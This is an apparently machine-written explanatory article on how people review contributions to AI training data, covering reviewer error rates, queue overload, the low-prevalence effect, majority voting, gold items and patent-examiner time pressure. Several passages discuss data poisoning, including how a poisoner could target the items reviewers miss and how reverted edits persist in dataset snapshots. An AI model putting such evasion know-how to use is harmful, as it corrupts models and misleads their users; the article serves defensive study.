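# Human Review of Contributions to AI Training Data Under Volume Pressure

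## What is human review of training contributions?

Human review of training contributions means having people check outside material before an AI model learns from it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. The content of that data therefore shapes how the model behaves, and much of it comes from people whom the developer has never met, including encyclopedia editors, programmers, scientists, paid annotators and chatbot users. A *contribution* here means any single item that such a person, or a program, submits and that may end up in training data. It can be an edit, a label, a rating, a written example, a paper or a piece of code. *Gatekeeping review* is a human decision to accept or reject a contribution before anyone publishes or uses it.

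Volunteers do some of this review, often years before a developer collects the data, and they do it for their own website rather than for AI. Staff at annotation companies also do some, but a great deal of text gets no human review.

### How outside material reaches a model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which shows roughly where the data comes from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; pages that OpenAI's own crawler copied; data from partners and other third parties; conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, where users' settings allow it; text that OpenAI's models generated; and examples that vendors and experienced professionals wrote for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which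 covers Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus datasets from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets and models.

On a public website, the site's own moderators review changes and judge whether they are good for the site. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes the unusually clear procedure at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Anyone can propose a change to someone else's post. If the proposer has fewer than 2,000 reputation points, the change waits in a queue, where reviewers approve, reject or improve it. It generally takes two approvals to publish a change and two rejections to discard it. Users above 2,000 points edit directly, without prior review. Between 2011 and May 2023, reviewers rejected 609,495 of 3,888,805 suggestions, about 16%,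 excluding those that failed only because two people were editing the same post at once.

On Wikipedia, an edit usually appears at once, and other editors may undo it afterwards. Most articles therefore have no gatekeeping review in the strict sense, although some editions hold certain edits until an experienced editor approves them. According to an interview in *The Internet Still Works*, disputes can go to third-party editors, then to community-elected volunteer administrators, and in serious cases to an arbitration committee. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) contrasts the steady scrutiny of popular articles with the thin coverage of niche ones.

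Paid annotation moves the review inside a company. The documentation for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, mentions data-labeling services and paid contractors. Such a vendor may handle nearly all of the work. For the test set in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the vendor recruited and trained the annotators and ran the quality control, and two different people judged each segment of text in two independent rounds.

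Many projects don't have two people review every item. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) built a training set of edited images, each paired with a short answer that the edit was supposed to make true. Twelve annotators from professional data companies judged whether each image supported its answer. One person reviewed each item, and 10% of the data received a second check. If an annotator failed that check, someone else reviewed that annotator's items from scratch. The annotators approved 28,960 of the 43,169 pairs that had already passed automatic checks, or about two thirds.

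The compilers of an open dataset fill the role that moderators fill on a website. A research group or a group of volunteers assembles and publishes the collection, and the developer who downloads it usually accepts or rejects it as a whole. Some of these datasets are compiled carefully and at a scale people can manage. For example, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons in which annotators from five countries chose among several chatbot answers. Others are much larger and more loosely compiled, such as LAION-5B, which consists of five billion captions and image addresses, without the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that the image a developer downloads from such an address may not be the one the maintainers indexed. Even a perfect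 review at the time of publication would therefore not guarantee what developers later download.

Only some code repositories have reviewers. In an established open-source project, a maintainer reads a proposed change and decides whether to merge it. But anyone can also open their own repository and add code without review, and a developer who gathers public code may well collect from both kinds. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes source files for the model Mellum2 that came from public repositories with permissive licences, with duplicates removed. Checking for licences and duplicates doesn't establish whether the code is sound.

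Material that gets past these people then goes through the developer's own filters, which are mostly programs. OpenAI lists quality filtering, duplicate removal and safety filtering. For illegal content, it lists keyword rules, matching against fingerprints of known files, and classifiers. It doesn't list any human readers. Outsiders can't find out much more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the official template for training data summaries requires only broad ranges for data sizes, partly to protect trade secrets. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, had found 80 of them and listed 46 other models that seemed to need one but had none. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C.

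### Measuring a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can err by accepting a bad contribution (a *miss*) or rejecting a good one (a *false alarm*). *Recall* is the share of bad contributions that the reviewer rejects, and *precision* is the share of rejected contributions that are bad. Whether a reviewer with high recall also has high precision depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of all contributions that are bad.

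Suppose 100,000 contributions come in and 1 in 1,000 is bad, which makes 100 bad items and 99,900 good ones. The reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, meaning that the reviewer rejects 2% of the good items. That sounds like competent work. The reviewer catches 90 bad items and misses 10, and also rejects 1,998 good items. Of 2,088 rejections, 90 are correct, so precision is about 4%. With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and prevalence $p$, the general formula is

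$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

The same reviewer would have a precision of 83% at a prevalence of 1 in 10, and 31% at 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 50 good items to about 1 in 1,100 for even half of the rejections to be correct.

Plain accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the reviewer in the example decides 98% of the items correctly, but someone who accepted everything unread would score 99.9%.

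How much the low precision matters depends on who is affected when good items are rejected. A developer with more text than it needs can discard 1,998 good items with little loss, and the screening reduces the share of bad items among those accepted from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. Cui and colleagues explicitly made this tradeoff by discarding items when annotators were uncertain about them. On a volunteer site, however, each false alarm affects a contributor, and Shanto and colleagues warn that repeated rejections without useful feedback may drive newcomers away.

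All of these measures also assume an agreed meaning of "bad", and a site's rejection rate is a poor guide to how many contributions are bad. In a random sample of 690 rejected edits, Shanto and colleagues found that 53% made changes of little substance, such as minor formatting, and 26% introduced something incorrect or harmful. If the sample is representative, reviewers caught such incorrect or harmful changes in roughly 4% of all suggestions. The true rate also includes any they missed, which cannot be counted from rejections alone.

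Some bad contributions are accidents, and some are *poisoning*, which means placing examples in training data on purpose to change how the trained model behaves. Carlini and colleagues note that modern neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their data, but even a minute share of deliberately planted examples can be enough to produce a targeted mistake. A reviewer's recall is an average over the bad items they see, so it depends on who submits them. A reviewer with 90% recall against careless contributors misses a scattered tenth of their errors. If a poisoner works out which kinds of bad items the reviewer misses and submits only those, the same reviewer's recall may be close to zero.

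### The arithmetic of reading

*Review capacity* is the number of contributions that available reviewers can judge in a given time. The *backlog* is the set of contributions still waiting for a decision, and it can quickly outgrow capacity. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that an AI translation tool called WikiVault increased the output needing review on Korean Wikipedia without adding capacity, and that editors had to create a separate category for the unreviewed articles and a team to work through them.

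Cui and colleagues report a pace of 500 items per annotator-hour, or about seven seconds each. At that pace, a million items would in principle take one person a working year of 2,000 hours. Seven seconds is enough to see whether a block in a picture is large or small, but not to check a written answer to a medical question. At five minutes each, a million items would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 working years. That is expensive, but a vendor with 300 annotators could finish in about seven weeks. The 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues published would take just under ten working years at the slower pace.

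Web text is too large for people to read in full. Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At 250 words a minute, the rate that *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses for college students, reading a trillion words would take four billion minutes, or about 33,000 working years. Current models learn from more than a trillion words. DeepSeek (2026) trained the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the usual estimate of three English words to four tokens, that is around 25 trillion words, which would take more than 800,000 working years to read. A thousand people reading full time would get through 30 billion words in a year, a little over a thousandth of the total. These estimates cover reading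 each word once and don't include time to check facts or run code.

People can read in full the ratings, labels and written examples that other people make specifically for training, in sets of up to some millions of items. No plausible amount of hiring would let them read all of a web crawl or a collection of public code at that scale.

Moderated websites fall in between, because their communities have already reviewed some of the content, a little at a time. If every Stack Overflow vote took a minute and every suggestion needed two votes, reviewing the 3.9 million suggestions took about 130,000 hours, the work of five or six full-time people over twelve years. A developer who scrapes the site benefits from that review but also gets the errors it missed. The review was also incomplete, because authors' changes to their own posts never entered the queue.

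### Patents, moderation and preprints as comparisons

Much of the useful evidence comes from institutions that have faced a similar problem for longer, because developers publish little about how often their reviewers make mistakes. Patent examiners decide whether an application describes something new and inventive enough to patent. Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Screeners at preprint servers, which publish research papers before peer review, decide whether a manuscript is fit to post.

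These three are useful comparisons partly because they have kept records for years, in the case of patents for much longer, and courts, appeal bodies and researchers have re-examined some of the decisions and measured the errors. An at least equally important reason is that their submitters want a monopoly, an audience or a publication, and adjust what they send to what gets accepted, as someone trying to poison training data would. Patents and research papers are also training data themselves. OpenAI lists patent and research repositories among the most relevant domains it crawled.

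The comparisons have limits, most obviously in time per item. A patent examiner has hours for an application, while the annotators in *DreamRealm* had seconds to judge whether a picture matched a short answer. The examiner's question is also much harder, so the patent record may not show the best that hurried reviewers can do. Content moderation is closer to annotation in pace.

The harm from a single error also differs. A wrongly granted patent can tie up a competitor for years, and a wrongly removed post silences somebody. One bad training example among billions will usually change nothing, and reviewing one item in *DreamRealm* cost 0.0568 yuan, less than a US cent. Reviewers of training data can therefore reject an item on doubt alone, which a patent office cannot do. The danger for them is missing many bad examples of the same kind.

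Errors in reviewing training data are harder to correct afterwards than errors in patent examination, preprint screening or content moderation. A court can revoke a patent, and a preprint server can withdraw a paper. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision to an outside body, and eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That figure covers only contested decisions, so it isn't the error rate of all moderation. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues observe that if a Wikipedia editor reverts a malicious change after a dataset's maintainers have taken their snapshot of the site, the change stays in the snapshot, and a model may still learn from it. There is also no rival company or angry user with a reason to contest a harmful contribution that reviewers missed,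 so the first sign of it may be the behaviour of the finished model.

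## Why does review get worse when queues are long and bad items rare?

A reviewer's first decision on a training example is often final, and two common conditions make that decision worse, even for conscientious reviewers. A long queue leaves less time for each item, and reviewers who see almost only good items come to expect them.

### Queues near full capacity

Suppose one reviewer can judge 10 contributions an hour, and contributions arrive at random moments. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a contribution's arrival to the decision on it is

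$$\text{average time to a decision} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

with both rates in items per hour. At 8 arrivals an hour, a decision takes 30 minutes on average. At 9.5 it takes 2 hours, and at 9.9 it takes 10 hours. From 10 arrivals an hour on, there is no stable average and the backlog grows without limit. At 12 an hour, for example, it would grow by about 16 items in every eight-hour day.

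Delays occur because the reviewer can't save idle time for later bursts of submissions. At 8 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, which leaves time to catch up after an occasional burst. At 9.9 an hour, the reviewer is idle for only 1% of the day, so a burst can delay other items for a long time. The average backlog, including the item under review, is 4 items in the first case and 99 in the second.

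It also matters how much the items differ. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before the reviewer starts on an item:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+c^2}{2} \cdot m$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, $m$ is the average time an item takes, and $c^2$ is the variance of that time divided by the square of its mean. For the reviewer with 8 arrivals an hour, $\rho$ is 0.8 and $m$ is six minutes. If every item took exactly six minutes, the average wait would be 12 minutes. In the simplest model, $c^2$ is 1, so an item waits 24 minutes on average and takes six to read, which gives the same 30 minutes as before. If most items were quick and a few were very long, so that $c^2$ was 4, the average wait would be an hour. Items therefore wait longer in a queue that mixes spelling corrections with long technical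 articles than in a uniform one, even when the average item takes no longer to review.

Facebook's planners found a similar pattern in a more realistic simulation. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes reviewers who were available for 1,660 hours and had 1,601 hours of work. The average item took 189 seconds from arrival to decision. Giving the same reviewers a second queue raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and the average time sevenfold, to 1,343 seconds. Spare time fell from 59 hours to 7, so the delay grew roughly as much as spare time shrank, as the simple formula would suggest. The example illustrates the simulator and doesn't measure Facebook's actual delays. Makhijani and colleagues also warn that textbook formulas can't predict those delays precisely, partly because arrivals and staffing change over time.

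Every item sent to a person delays the items behind it, and Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that a platform should count this delay as a cost when it decides what people review. The cost can be surprisingly large. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, an additional item takes the reviewer six minutes, but it adds about 38 hours to the combined waiting time of the other items. (The average backlog is arrivals divided by spare capacity. Differentiating that gives 40 hours per additional item, of which the item itself waits 2.)

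### What an overloaded organisation can do

An organisation with a long review queue can hire more reviewers if it has the money and can find suitable people. Otherwise it can let items wait, read them faster, read fewer of them, refuse some contributions, or automate review.

Letting items wait does little harm when nobody needs a particular one soon, which is often true of training data. But a queue can only absorb a temporary surge. If arrivals stay above capacity, the organisation eventually has to discard part of the backlog or accept it unread. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal under these conditions because submitters can easily increase their output while review capacity grows slowly.

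Reading faster raises capacity directly, at the price of more misses. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the chance that an error survives a review of length $r$ is

$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)e^{-\kappa r}$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of an error before review, $p_\infty$ is the part that no amount of reading removes, and $\kappa$ is the reviewer's skill. The first minutes catch most of the errors that reading can catch, and later minutes catch fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that every two minutes of reading halve the findable errors that remain. Six minutes leave an eighth of them, and four minutes leave a quarter. A reviewer who goes from six minutes to four then misses twice as many findable errors. However, capacity also rises from 10 items an hour to 15, and at 9.9 arrivals an hour the average time to a decision drops from 10 hours to about 12 minutes. A manager will notice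 the shorter queue almost at once and may never find out about the misses.

A reviewer can also skip the items that look safe. In the same model, the best policy is to read an item only if its apparent risk of being wrong exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $K$ is the harm from an error that escapes and $\theta$ is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. Congestion raises $\theta$, so the reviewer skips more items and spends less time on the rest. In a numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky items more common, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would now pass an item with a 30% chance of error unread, at a time when there were more such items. These are the results of a model with chosen parameters, and nobody observed real reviewers doing this. I would expect the problem to be worse for training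 data, though, if the organisation doesn't feel the harm from escaped errors and so sets $K$ too low.

Refusing some submissions reduces the number that reach reviewers. The preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026, in addition to an existing limit of three active submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) points out that a quota can also improve quality without the server judging any papers, because authors who know which of their papers are best will submit those and hold back the others. The quota disadvantages honest authors with a third good paper, and the screening works only as well as authors can rank their own work.

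Automation helps only if it saves human time overall. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that take a person an hour on average with tasks where a machine writes a draft and a person checks it for half an hour. In 15% of the assisted tasks, the check misses an error that has to be repaired later, so assisted tasks take 0.85 hours on average. If the manual workload exceeded the team's capacity by 10%, the team would have to use machine drafts for at least 61% of tasks to stop the backlog from growing. If the excess were 20%, even using them for every task would not be enough. When the manual team is busy less than about 76% of the time, machine drafts make the average wait longer, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. Missed errors in training data seldom come back as repair work, so automation may look more efficient there than it is.

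### The prevalence effect

Even a reviewer with plenty of time tends to miss a larger share of bad items when they are rare. Psychologists first studied this closely in visual search, because airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely present. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of breast screening in North America, where three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. Laboratory experiments, by contrast, had usually put a target in half of the images.

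In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether that difference mattered. When they cut the share of simulated bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. This is called the *prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites several experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below.

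Such a rise may occur because people become worse at telling targets from other items, or because they demand more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the threshold for reporting a target (a standardised difference of 1.80), but no reliable change in the ability to tell the items apart. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller than the estimate, because small studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

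A higher threshold can be rational. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how bad each contribution is, and the average bad item lies two standard deviations above the average good one, with both groups following a normal distribution. A threshold halfway between the averages misses 16% of bad items and rejects 16% of good ones. If half of all items are bad, no other threshold produces fewer mistakes. But if only one in ten is bad, the threshold with the fewest mistakes is higher. It misses 54% of bad items and rejects just under 2% of good ones, and total mistakes fall from 16% of all items to 7%. A reviewer whose employer rewards accuracy therefore has good reason to use the higher threshold, but it is a bad policy when missing a bad item does more harm than rejecting a good one.

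Hurry and rarity also worsen each other's effects. If faster reading cuts the distance between good and bad items from two standard deviations to one, the threshold with the fewest mistakes accepts almost everything, including 96% of the bad items. Real reviewers may not move their threshold that far, but weaker evidence gives them more reason to rely on the expectation that an item is good.

Lapses in attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, changing what reviewers expect will fix only part of the problem.

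### Why majority voting can fail

Annotation companies often collect several answers for each item and take the majority, hoping individual errors cancel out. Epping, Caplin and colleagues show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) that this can backfire when bad items are rare. They first reanalysed two experiments in which Vanderbilt University students judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which the instructions described as cancerous cells. Three medical specialists had supplied the correct answers.

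In one of two experiments, 39 students saw blocks of images with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students began with evenly mixed blocks and then saw 12 blocks with either 10% or 90% blasts. The experimenters announced the proportion before each block and gave feedback only during practice. Misses increased as blasts became rarer, and at 10% prevalence the average student missed 51.1% of them.

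Epping and colleagues simulated a crowd by drawing seven answers at random for each image and taking the majority, and they repeated this 100 times. The crowd missed fewer blasts than individuals did at every prevalence except 10%, where it missed more. At 90% prevalence, the crowd raised more false alarms than individuals did.

The reason is easiest to see with three raters. If each is right about a blast with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least two of them are right with probability

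$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

A majority vote of three independent raters is right more often than a single rater when $p$, the chance that one rater is right, is between one half and one, and less often when $p$ is below one half. At a miss rate of 51.1%, one rater correctly identifies 48.9% of blasts, and a majority of three identifies about 48.4%. A majority of seven would identify about 47.6%, so an organisation that paid for seven answers would get a slightly less accurate result than if it had paid for one.

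The formula assumes that all bad items are equally hard to catch, which they aren't. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A majority vote of three reviewers then catches 97% of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, overall recall stays at 50%, but the share of hard items that get through rises from 90% to 97%. So voting may not help with the items that matter most, even when average recall is above one half.

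Rejecting an item on one vote out of three would do better here. If raters erred independently, recall would rise from 48.9% to about 87%. False alarms would also rise, to nearly three times the individual rate if that rate was low. The gain in recall would be smaller if raters shared a bias, because they would miss the same items.

### Gold items, probabilities and recalibration

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged the same kind of cells. A third of the images were *gold items*, which have a known answer and are used to test or train reviewers. Participants saw the correct answer after each gold item, and only these items counted towards the prizes. They got no feedback on the other two thirds, 20% of which showed blasts.

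The researchers set blasts at either 20% or 50% of the gold items and asked participants for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider. A different group of 67 to 75 people took part in each of the four combinations.

When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individuals missed around 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images, with either type of answer. When 50% were, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the unlabelled images contained the same number of blasts. An organisation can therefore shift its reviewers' threshold by changing the mix of gold items, without telling them anything or changing the real work.

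Asking reviewers for probabilities helped once the researchers combined the answers. In the groups with 20% blasts among the gold items, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer. A reviewer who leans towards "no" but isn't sure can answer 40%, and the average keeps the doubt that a "no" vote would discard.

The last remedy was recalibration, which corrects probabilities after people have given them. It uses the formula

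$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $f(p)$ is the corrected one, and the gold items determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A positive $\beta$ raises all the probabilities, and $\alpha$ makes them more or less extreme.

In the groups where 20% of the gold items were blasts, correcting each person separately raised the individual miss rate to 58%, and the crowd's was about 55%. This was probably partly due to a lack of data, since someone who completed the minimum of 200 images had seen about 67 gold items, and only about 13 of those were blasts. But the crowd's averages were wrong in a consistent way. About three quarters of the images to which the crowd gave a probability between 29% and 43% were blasts. A second correction, applied to the crowd's averages, moved many of these images above 50%. The miss rate fell to about 9%, with a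 false alarm rate of only about 3%.

Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images. Classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels from reviewers whose gold items were 20% blasts missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels themselves, so they had picked up most, but not all, of the reviewers' bias. Among the label sets from the 20% groups, the recalibrated crowd labels produced the models that missed the fewest blasts. In every case, the models' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels.

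An earlier and larger study on the same platform supports changing the mix of gold items. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) collected more than 300,000 judgements of skin lesions from 803 people. When people received feedback during a block, they reported cancer more readily in the next block if half the lesions had been cancerous, and less readily if 20% had been. The influence lasted through the whole next block, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded over a day or more. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next one.

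The evidence from professional screening is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short runs in which targets were common and searchers received feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each case.

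More false alarms are a serious drawback when bad items are very rare. When reviewers miss 9% of bad items and wrongly reject 3% of good ones, 88% of their rejections are correct if 20% of items are bad. If the same error rates held when only 1 in 1,000 items was bad, 3% of rejections would be correct. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of gold items, one with the real prevalence to measure errors and another with a deliberately chosen mix to train reviewers.

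### From cell images to text and hostile contributors

When one type of item is rare, reviewers sometimes make more mistakes on the common type rather than missing the rare one. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, in uneven mixes like those a machine filter might pass on to people. Participants didn't know the mix and received no feedback. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on the rare type didn't fall. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row.

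Feedback and expectations probably explain much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "no target" in experiments that gave feedback after every item. The Vanderbilt students got no feedback during the main task, but they had been told how rare blasts would be. An annotator who sees realistic gold items all day is likely to learn that bad items are rare and start missing them. An annotator who gets no feedback and expects many bad items may instead reject too many good ones.

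There is some direct evidence for text. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. This task is closer to reviewing contributions than examining cells is, because the bad emails were designed to deceive. But a person in the 1% group would have seen only about three attacks, which makes precise estimates difficult. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, another email experiment, used equal numbers of hostile and honest messages because a realistic mix would have required people to read far more.

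People miss many hostile messages even when these are common. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants mistook 25.3% of phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11.2% of legitimate emails for phishing. Their overall accuracy of 82.1% implies that nearly half the emails were phishing. They would probably have missed a larger share if phishing emails had been rare.

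The exact numbers from the cell experiments shouldn't be applied to training data. Epping and colleagues note that they studied a single task with two possible answers, and that the effect may differ in areas such as content moderation. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2–5% of cases, and few went below 1%, but poisoned examples could be far rarer than that.

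Hostile contributors also weaken the remedies. Recalibration worked on the cells partly because the gold items and the unlabelled images came from the same pool, so reviewers' errors on the gold items predicted their errors on the rest. But a poisoner can submit examples unlike any of the gold items. Balanced gold items make reviewers more willing to reject what looks suspicious, but they don't help reviewers catch a harmful example that looks just like a good one.

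## What do patent offices show about examining under time pressure?

Patent examiners work under fixed time allowances throughout their careers, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) records their decisions. Researchers can therefore follow examiners for years as their time per application shrinks, which a short laboratory experiment doesn't allow.

The US patent office employed 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The patent office received about 527,000 new applications that year and granted about 365,000 patents, some of them on applications from earlier years.

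A patent application contains *claims*, which define what the patent would cover. The examiner checks them against four legal requirements. The invention must be of a kind that the law allows people to patent, it must be new, it must not be an obvious extension of earlier inventions, and the application must describe it clearly. To judge novelty and obviousness, the examiner searches the *prior art*, which is earlier patents, articles and other publications. The examiner then sends the applicant an *office action*, a letter that allows or rejects the claims. After a rejection, the applicant can amend the claims or argue against the decision, and the examiner decides again.

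### Hours and counts

Examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and the search can take half of that. The allowance depends on the technology and the examiner's seniority. In an example from GAO, one examiner gets 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 hours for satellite communication. A junior examiner gets 30.2 hours for the fishing lure, more than twice what the most senior examiners get.

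The office measures output in *counts*. A first office action earns 1.25 counts, and later steps earn up to 0.5. Each examiner has an output goal, which depends on grade, technology and hours worked. A longer search earns no extra counts, so an examiner who spends three extra hours on one application has to save them on others or work them unpaid. Examiners told GAO that some applicants exploit this pressure by making heavy amendments late and submitting long lists of references.

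GAO held six focus groups in 2024 with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most groups, examiners said they often didn't complete a thorough search. In all six, examiners said they did examination work on their own time. Some said they took paid leave and examined applications during it, because leave lowers their output goal. The official hours therefore understate the time that some applications get. Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness, but not similar bonuses for quality. The groups were small and voluntary, so they are better evidence that these pressures exist than of how common they are.

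### Promotions as a natural experiment

Examiners who feel short of time might still decide correctly. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, tested this using examiners' promotions on the General Schedule, the US federal pay scale. Each promotion from GS-7 to GS-14 cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10–15%, so examiners at GS-14 have about half the hours per application that they had at GS-7.

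Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at one grade with the same examiner's decisions at other grades, and adjusted for changes from year to year. Simply comparing senior with junior examiners would be misleading, because the people who stay and win promotion may have been more lenient from the start. Supervisors assign applications within a technical unit largely at random, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases.

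The data covered 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards that reached a final outcome by July 2012, and 68% of them ended in a patent. Staff rosters obtained through freedom of information requests gave the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners. The table shows the hours for a simple technology and a complex one, and how far the grant rate at each grade exceeded the rate at GS-7.

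| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| GS-13, with partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 |

The rise from GS-7 to GS-14 was smaller in stricter comparisons. It was 10.8 points after a separate adjustment for years of experience, and 9.3 points among examiners tracked from GS-7 through GS-14. Even 9.3 points is large for a decision that should depend on the invention.

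Experience alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while examiners stayed at the same grade. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than examiners new to that grade. If examiners became more lenient with experience, the rate should have kept rising between promotions.

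Examiners also appeared to search less. A granted patent lists the prior art that the applicant and the examiner each supplied. On average, examiners supplied 54.5% of the references, but that share was 4 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. The share of rejections that cited obviousness fell by 4.4 points, from an overall average of 45%. Obviousness rejections take especially long to write, because the examiner usually has to find several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

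The most serious rival explanation is that promotion also reduces supervision. Examiners can sign some of their own office actions in the upper stage of GS-13 and all of them at GS-14, so they may become careless when nobody checks their work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. Supervisors may have relaxed informally at those stages, and Frakes and Wasserman can't rule that out. They think time is the likelier cause, partly because obviousness rejections fell the most, while rejections for unsuitable subject matter, which don't require a search of the prior art, didn't fall.

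Time pressure leads examiners to grant more patents, rather than make more mistakes in both directions, partly because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who can't state a reason to reject an application must grant the patent. If reviewers instead reject when in doubt, as the annotators in *DreamRealm* did, time pressure is more likely to make them reject good items than accept bad ones.

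Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had the hours allotted to a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. The version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* (Frakes and Wasserman 2017) reaches the same main conclusions.

### Are the extra patents weaker?

A higher grant rate could be an improvement if junior examiners reject too many good applications. The claim that too little review time leads to invalid patents assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, so Frakes and Wasserman looked for signs that the extra patents were worse.

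Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to let worthless ones lapse. Across all examiner grades, owners renewed an average of 89% of patents after four years and 72% after eight. They were about 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if it came from a GS-14 examiner rather than a GS-7 examiner, and 42 points less likely after eight years.

These differences look too large for the extra patents alone to explain. The estimates above imply grant rates of about 54% with GS-7 hours and 73% at GS-14, so the extra patents would make up about 26% of what a GS-14 examiner grants. Even if owners renewed none of the extra patents and all of the rest, the renewal rate would fall by only 26 points, not 42. The 42-point drop comes from a narrow group of patents that the office issued between 2002 and 2005. Renewal also measures commercial value, and a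 valid patent may be worth nothing.

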